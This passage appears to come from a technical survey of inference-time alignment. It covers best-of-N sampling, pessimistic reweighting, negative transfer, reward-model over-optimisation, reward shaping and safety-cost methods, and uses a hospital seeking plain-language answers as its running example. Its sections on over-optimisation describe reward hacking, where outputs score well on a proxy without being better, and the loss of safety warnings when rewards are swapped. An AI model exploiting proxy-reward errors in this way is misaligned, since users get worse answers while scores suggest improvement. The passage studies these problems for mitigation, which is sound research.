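A simpler form of coverage is the chance γ that a single sample is good. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) note in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* that (1/γ) log(1/δ) samples are enough to include a good one with probability at least 1 − δ. If only C is good, 44 samples from the baseline model are enough for a 95% chance, compared with 15 from the reference model. The program must then recognise the good response.

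Huang and colleagues analyse what happens when it can't do so reliably. A program selects responses using an available reward r̂, while the user cares about another reward r*. Their concern is errors in a learned reward model, but the mathematics also describes a hospital that selects by helpfulness when it wants plain language. Let ε be the root-mean-square difference between the two rewards on the sampler's responses. For any selection method and any attainable C of at least 16, there are rewards for which the expected loss relative to π* is at least

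¼ ε √C

With ε = 0.1, this loss is 0.1 for C = 16 and 0.25 for C = 100. More computation can't remove it, because the available reward doesn't contain the missing information.

For best-of-N, they prove an upper bound on the loss that has the form

R_max C log(R_max/ε)/N + ε √N

up to constant factors, where R_max is the largest possible reward. The first term falls as N grows, because the batch is more likely to contain a good response. The second rises, because a larger batch is also more likely to contain a response that r̂ greatly overrates. With R_max = 1, C = 10 and ε = 0.01, and leaving out the constants, the bound is 0.56 for N = 100, 0.31 for N = 440 and 1.0 for N = 10,000.

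The actual loss can rise with N, not just the bound proved for it. For large N, Huang and colleagues construct cases in which the loss grows roughly as ε√N. They also show that no choice of N can guarantee a loss much below ε^(2/3), even when C is small. Best-of-N does better if the largest ratio π*/π_s is also small, but this ratio can be exponentially larger than the average.

Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, uses weights that grow linearly with the reward instead of exponentially:

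π(y|x) = π_s(y|x) · max{0, (r̂(x, y) − λ)/η}

The parameter η controls how cautious the method is, and λ makes the probabilities add up to one. The program draws N responses and finds the λ for which their average weight is 1. It then draws a second batch, accepts each response with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts. The distribution defined by these weights is optimal under a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which equals (C − 1)/2 and so directly penalises poor coverage.

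If the reference model is the sampler, r̂ is the target reward and η = 0.5, then A, B and C get weights of 0.3, 1.3 and 2.3 and probabilities of 15%, 39% and 46%. For rewards between 0 and 1, no weight can exceed 11 when η = 0.1, whereas a KL penalty with β = 0.1 can make a rare response up to 22,000 times as likely.

Up to constants, the loss of the pessimistic method is at most ε√C + ηC + ε²/η. Setting η = ε/√C makes each term equal to ε√C, which matches the general lower bound. With the numbers used for best-of-N, the sum is about 0.09, compared with 0.31 for best-of-N at its best N, and both methods need a similar number of samples. Increasing N further doesn't weaken the pessimistic method's guarantee. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell as N grew, while the pessimistic method didn't show this decline. The user still has to choose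 η, and the best value depends on ε and C, which are usually unknown.

### When transfer makes performance worse

Negative transfer occurs when reusing earlier learning gives a worse result than starting without it, as in the A, B, C example. The baseline model has a higher average target reward than the reference model, 0.45 against 0.35, but it also incurs a KL penalty of 0.22. On the penalised objective, it therefore scores 0.29 below the target model, while the reference model scores only 0.16 below.

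The reference model is itself the optimum for a reward that is always zero, so its reward gap is r. This makes it possible to compare the two starting points with the same formula. If the target and baseline rewards are jointly normal over the reference model's responses, the losses are

reference model: Var(r)/(2β)
baseline model: Var(r − r_BL)/(2β)

The baseline model is better only if the correlation between the two rewards exceeds σ_BL/(2σ), where σ_BL and σ are the standard deviations of the baseline and target rewards. If the standard deviations are equal, the correlation must be above 0.5. In the table, both standard deviations and β are 1. The last column shows the results when the user first weakens the baseline model's alignment by the best factor λ, using the realignment formula for whole responses.

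| Correlation | Loss, reference model | Loss, baseline model | Loss, weakened baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Here the best λ equals the correlation, so any positive correlation gives some benefit. The variance of the gap also determines how many samples reweighting needs, so at a correlation of 0.3 the reference model is also the more efficient sampler.

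Work on reinforcement learning shows another way in which transfer can fail. Chai, Chen and Fan (2025), in *Deep Transfer Q-Learning for Offline Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, study decisions made in several stages, for which there are few data on the target task but many on related ones. They show that simply pooling the data biases the estimated values. The optimal value of an action differs between two tasks by

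(difference in immediate reward) + (difference in expected future value)

The first term is comparatively easy to estimate from observed rewards. The second depends on the best later decisions in each task, so it is hard to learn or check. In text generation, the reward arrives only at the end, so the second term accounts for the whole difference at every earlier token.

Chai and colleagues remove this term by working backwards from the last stage. For each sample from a related task, they replace the future value with the current estimate for the target task, weighted for differences between the tasks in how actions lead to new states. For text, these weights are always 1. A hospital could apply the idea when training a network to predict token values from the baseline model's stored responses. It would train each token's value towards the best value the network predicts for the next token,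 instead of using only the score of the finished response. The values would then no longer be based on the baseline model writing the rest of the response, although the stored responses would still have to include good continuations.

A user with several models to choose from may also pick the wrong one. *Pessimism Principle Can Be Effective* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) addresses negative transfer from multiple sources by optimising a conservative estimate of performance on the target task. This gives a lower bound on performance that improves with the quality of the sources.

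A simple version for language models is to compare lower confidence limits instead of averages. Suppose one model averages 0.62 on ten responses and another averages 0.58 on 200, with a standard deviation of 0.3 for both. If the lower limit is set two standard errors below the average, the limits are 0.43 and 0.54, so the second model is the cautious choice. The comparison should include the reference model so that the user can decide against transfer.

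### Checks on a sample of prompts

A user can test a baseline model on a few dozen typical prompts before relying on it. Suppose the hospital draws 64 responses to each of 30 prompts from its reference model, a general chat model and a model that another organisation aligned to patient information. The hospital wants β = 0.1, and target scores lie between 0 and 1. The figures below are invented averages over the prompts.

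| Reading | Reference model | General chat model | Patient-information model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the reward gap, divided by β | 1.6 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Effective sample size, out of 64 | 11 | 4 | 19 |
| Best target score among 64 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Average target score | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| KL divergence from the reference model | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Average target score − β × KL | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.46 |

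The hospital should compute the standard deviation of the gap separately for each prompt, because differences between prompts don't matter. If it doesn't know the baseline reward, it can use the standard deviation of the log of the implicit-reward weights. If the gap is normally distributed, a standard deviation of 1.2 implies an effective fraction of 24% and a loss of 0.07 if the hospital uses the model uncorrected. A standard deviation of 2.5 implies an effective fraction of 0.2% and a loss of 0.31. The general chat model is therefore a poor choice for either approach.

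An effective sample size of four is too small for a stable weighted estimate, but 19 may be enough for a rough one. A batch can miss the responses with the largest weights, so the hospital should repeat the check with more samples. If increasing the batch from 64 to 256 raises the effective sample size only from 19 to 25, the larger batch probably included high-weight responses that the first one missed.

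The best target score is a check on coverage. If leaflets that patients found easy to read score about 0.85, the patient-information model can produce text of that quality within 64 attempts, but the general chat model typically can't. If none of the 64 responses to a prompt reaches 0.85, the model probably reaches that score less than 5% of the time on that prompt. The hospital would then need a much larger batch, or guided decoding with accurate token values.

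Finally, the hospital should compare each model with the reference model. The general chat model has a higher average target score than the reference model, 0.52 against 0.40, but its best response is worse and the KL penalty more than cancels its advantage, so the reference model would be a better starting point. The patient-information model does better than the reference model on every measure except the divergence, which is zero for the reference model by definition. The hospital should also check individual prompts, because a model with good averages may still do badly on a particular kind of question, such as those about doses for children. It could start from the reference model for those prompts.

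## When the target reward is an imperfect measure

The target reward is in practice a learned model that only approximates what the user wants, although the results so far treat it as exact. The hospital's plain-language reward is learned from a limited number of patients' judgements, so it will overrate some responses. Ordinary sampling rarely produces the most overrated ones, but a method that searches for high scores finds them more often as it searches harder. Researchers call this reward over-optimisation or reward hacking. Lambert describes typical symptoms in lecture slides on RLHF, such as long, confident answers that score well without being more helpful.

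### When a higher score means a worse answer

Errors in a reward model don't always do harm. Suppose the learned reward r̂ is the true reward r* plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. The expected true reward of a response with a given score is then

E[r* | r̂] = mean of r* + (r̂ − mean of r̂) · Var(r*)/[Var(r*) + Var(noise)]

If the noise has a quarter of the variance of the true reward, 80% of any gain in score is a gain in true reward, so selecting harder on such a score always helps.

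Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, showed that real reward models behave worse than this. Human judgements are expensive, so a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters took the place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, which served to train and validate smaller proxy reward models. The experimenters then optimised a language model against each proxy, with best-of-N or PPO, and scored the results with the gold model. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, the gain in gold reward followed these curves:

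best-of-N: R = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, which is a KL divergence of 6.25 nats and corresponds to N of about 1,400. The best-of-N formula came from data up to N = 1,000 and predicted the results up to N = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks where log d = a/b − 1.

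Larger proxies and more preference data gave higher gold rewards. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A KL penalty did not improve the gold reward at a given divergence, so its effect resembled stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

The problem also occurs in training without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4 win rates in place of the gold reward. Correcting for length did not remove the decline. The 2025 analysis by Huang and colleagues added the lower bound described earlier, which holds however much computation is used.

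The most recent work asks how far a given amount of preference data allows a model to move. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, assume that true rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. They prove that no method can raise the average true reward by more than

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The second term arises because M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. Even perfect knowledge of those responses would only allow a program to pick the best of them, and the best of n normal values is on average at most σ√(2 log n) above the mean.

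With M = 300,000 and p = 0.001, the second term is 6.4 nats and the largest possible gain is 3.6σ. Ten times as much data raises these figures to 8.7 nats and 4.2σ. Moving further than the data supports cannot raise this limit and risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

Aouad and colleagues tested the growth rate with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The square-root-logarithmic form explained 97% to 99% of the variation. The formula shows how slowly data helps, but users can't work out from it where to stop because p is hard to measure.

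### What transfer adds to the problem

In both sets of experiments, the proxies learned from responses from the kind of model that the experimenters later optimised. A user who transfers alignment often combines one developer's reward model with another's baseline model, and the reward model's training data may not include text like the baseline's.

Suppose a reward model is off by 0.05 on ordinary prose and by 0.8 on bulleted answers. If bulleted answers make up 1% of the reward model's training text, its root-mean-square error on that text is 0.09. If they make up half of the baseline model's answers, the error on the baseline's text is 0.57, which we could not tell from a good benchmark score.

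Indirect transfer amplifies such errors, because overrating a response by e multiplies its importance weight by exp(e/β). With β = 0.1, overrating a response by 0.3 makes its weight about 20 times too large. If the errors are normally distributed with standard deviation s and independent of everything else that affects the weights, the reweighted responses are overrated by s²/β on average. With β = 0.1, that is 0.1 for s = 0.1 and 0.9 for s = 0.3.

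The KL divergence from the reference model is also a less useful warning sign than in ordinary alignment. The baseline model has already moved away from the reference model because it was aligned to another reward, so the total divergence doesn't show how strongly the target reward has been optimized.

The other difficulty would remain even if the target reward model made no errors in what it measures. Correcting for the baseline reward removes all of that reward's influence, including parts the user would have wanted to keep. For example, training on the helpfulness reward may have taught the chat model to warn about side effects or refuse dangerous requests. If these behaviours don't affect the plain-language reward, the target model shows them only about as often as the reference model does. It may give warnings even less often, since they make a leaflet longer and harder to read. The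 target reward would not show that these behaviours had become less frequent.

One response is to keep the old reward and add the target reward to it. This preserves that behaviour but requires a compromise wherever the two rewards conflict.

Chittepu and colleagues sampled responses from a model that had received only supervised fine-tuning and selected the best of 20 by helpfulness alone. A separate cost model, which scores harmfulness, rated the selected responses as highly harmful. This result is relevant to the loss of safety behaviour because exactly replacing the baseline reward leaves a similar setup, with a reference model, a target reward and no other alignment. But the experiment doesn't show how much safer an aligned baseline would have been.

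The choice of judge also matters. GPT-4o-mini rated the same responses about as harmless as those selected with a safety penalty. Its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73 across methods and settings, compared with 0.13 for the dedicated reward and cost models. A general judge like this one, or the one used to test Transfer Q*, could therefore miss a loss of safety behaviour.

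### Reshaping the reward

*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, from February 2026, treats the problem of a biased base model as a Stackelberg game. The leader moves first, choosing a reward in anticipation of the follower's best response. The follower is the model that is optimal for that reward under the KL penalty. If the reward is capped, the leader's best choice gives the maximum to responses above a threshold and zero to those below it.

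Wang and colleagues find the threshold m by solving

E_ref[w(y) (r(y) − m)] = 0

where w(y) is exp(cap/β) for responses that score at least m and 1 for the others. The left side falls as m rises, so a program can find the solution by repeatedly halving an interval. It estimates the average from ten responses per prompt. Because a hard threshold reacts abruptly to small errors in the score, the practical version replaces it with a smooth S-shaped curve.

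In the A, B, C example with β = 0.5 and a cap of 1, the threshold is 0.71, so only C gets the reward. The probabilities of A, B and C become 22%, 13% and 65%. The average target reward is 0.71, compared with 0.68 without shaping, but the KL divergence from the reference model rises from 0.32 to 0.47. The original reward with β = 0.4 would give an average of 0.74 at almost the same divergence.

This holds generally, because the KL-penalised optimum has the highest average reward of any distribution with the same divergence. The argument for shaping therefore depends on the cap, which prevents the program from favouring one response over another by more than a factor of exp(cap/β), or 7.4 in the example, however badly the reward model overrates the favoured response.

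In six comparisons using ARGS and controlled decoding, shaping raised the average reward by 0.10 to 0.32 points over the same method without shaping. GPT-4 rated the shaped responses at least as good as the unshaped ones on 59% to 75% of 300 prompts. Simply cutting off high rewards was less reliable. In one test of controlled decoding, the cutoff lowered the average reward from 3.10 to 2.96, while shaping raised it to 3.37.

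Wang and colleagues also trained a value network on ordinary Reddit-style prompts and tested it on malicious ones, where shaping again gave the highest reward. The same model wrote the responses and the same reward model scored them, so the test could not reveal errors in that reward model.

All these experiments used Qwen3-8B and Llama3-8B-Instruct as generic base models and did not correct for a baseline reward. In transfer, shaping would also counteract the baseline model's own alignment, some of which the user may want to keep.

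### Calibrating a mixture of scores

*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, from May 2026, uses the weighted product of models and rewards described earlier to allow for errors in both. With one reference model and one reward, the distribution is proportional to

π_ref(y|x)^u · exp(v r̂(x, y))

Changing u is called tempering. Setting u above 1 concentrates probability on the reference model's most likely responses, while v sets the influence of the reward.

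Suppose the reference model assigns a probability of 60% to the correct answer to a yes-or-no question, while the reward favours the wrong answer by odds of three to one. With u = v = 1, the probability of the correct answer falls to 33%. Setting v = 0 and u = 2 raises it to 69%. A negative v is useful if the reward is wrong more often than chance. In this example, v = −0.5 with u = 1 gives 72%.

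A calibration program learns the weights by sampling candidates for prompts with checkable answers, computing how often the weighted selection would pick a correct one, and adjusting the weights to raise that rate. Wang and colleagues first tested this on ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice questions with pictures, using an artificial reward model whose accuracy they could set. LLaVA-1.5-7B alone answered 63.4% correctly when sampling and 66.1% when it always gave its most likely answer. With a poor reward model, selection accuracy fell back to about these levels if v was limited to zero or above. If v could be negative, selection accuracy rose again when the reward model's accuracy was below about 40%, roughly the level of guessing.

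A second test combined four small language models on GSM8K math problems. One model wrote up to 200 answers, and the program selected among them using all four models' average log-probabilities in place of learned reward models. The last column shows results when the program picks the answer with the highest weighted score.

| Model writing the answers | Alone | Most accurate best-of-N baseline | Calibrated selection |
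|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 59.4% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 63.2% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 75.5% | 76.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 84.5% | 84.3% |

Most of the improvement came from selecting among many answers with a good scorer. Calibration added 1.4 to 3.4 points for the three weaker models and nothing for the strongest.

Both tests used generic models, and Wang and colleagues list safety among the objectives still to be evaluated. Each calibration required 200 questions with known answers. The hospital would need patients' ratings instead, and if those ratings measured only plainness, they would provide no basis for giving weight to a safety score.

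### Adding a safety cost

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, from July 2026, supplies the missing safety measure directly. Its method, LARA, uses the score r − λc described earlier, with λ set by a limit on average cost. Calibration for Llama-3.2-3B used 2,000 prompts with 20 responses each. Best-of-20 then gave these results, where a lower cost means less harmful text:

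| Limit on average cost | Computed λ | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | no solution | – |

At the exact optimum, average cost falls at a rate of Var(c)/β as λ rises. Near the lowest cost the model can reach, the remaining responses have similar costs, so the variance is small and λ has to increase sharply to lower the average further. At that point the selection almost ignores helpfulness. No value of λ can meet a limit of −5, because the model doesn't produce responses that are safe enough.

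On 1,024 test prompts, best-of-20 with λ = 0.6 had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness among the decoding methods, according to the dedicated reward and cost models. It was more helpful than a model fine-tuned with SafeDPO, a variant of DPO that accounts for safety, and about as harmless. Safe RLHF, which trains the model against both scores, did better. The token-by-token methods were less helpful than the unguided model.

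Chittepu and colleagues tested LARA only on Llama and Qwen models after supervised fine-tuning, not on a baseline aligned to another reward. A user who replaces a baseline reward could still add a cost in this way to recover a particular behaviour. The added cost would protect only what the cost model measures, and that model also makes errors. A limit on the average cost also allows rare but severe failures.

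### Which rewards labelled responses can teach

These methods start with an already trained reward model. In August 2026, Hanneke and colleagues asked when labelled data is enough to learn to select good responses. In their setting, each response is either good or bad. The learner trains on several labelled responses to each prompt and must later pick a good response from a new set. The sampling model must produce a good response with at least a fixed probability γ. They often refer to preference data, but their theorem uses these good-or-bad labels, and they leave true preference pairs as an open problem.

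Hanneke and colleagues prove that selection is learnable if and only if the class of rewards that might be the true one has a finite alignment dimension. For d pairs of responses, each with its prompt, there are 2^d ways to make one response in each pair good and the other bad. The alignment dimension is the largest d for which the class can produce all 2^d patterns on some set of d pairs.

A class can have a dimension of zero even when learning the reward is impossible. Suppose that every question has a standard leaflet, which is always acceptable, and a customised one, which may or may not be. With infinitely many questions, no finite data set reveals which customised leaflets are acceptable. The program can still choose correctly by picking the standard leaflet whenever the samples include it. If a large enough sample doesn't include it, the customised leaflet is almost certainly acceptable,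 because the model must produce something acceptable with probability γ. A reward model that fits all the training data might rate both leaflets as acceptable, so choosing by its ratings could give the wrong one.

Another example shows that no method that first learns a binary (good or bad) reward and then optimises it can succeed on every learnable class. Whether a graded reward would avoid this is an open question. Pessimism accepts only responses that are good under every reward consistent with the data. It can also fail, because there may be no such response.

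The method that works for every learnable class trains a comparator to tell a good response from a bad one, then runs a tournament among the candidates and returns the one with the most wins. If the comparator correctly judges every pair of one good and one bad response, each good response beats all the bad ones. A bad response can beat only the other bad ones, so it has fewer wins than any good response.

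About (k²/ε)(d + log(1/δ)) labelled prompts are sufficient for the guarantee, leaving out constants and smaller factors. k is the number of candidates, ε is the permitted error rate and δ is the chance that training fails. With γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, k is 37. For d = 1 and δ = 0.05, the formula then gives about 110,000 prompts, though fewer may be enough in practice.

The work contains no experiments. Its theorem applies to any sampling model that produces good responses often enough, which could include an aligned baseline. But the theorem assumes that the reward model's training responses come from the same model as the later candidates. A hospital relying on this guarantee would have to train its reward model on patients' labels of the baseline model's own responses, not another model's.
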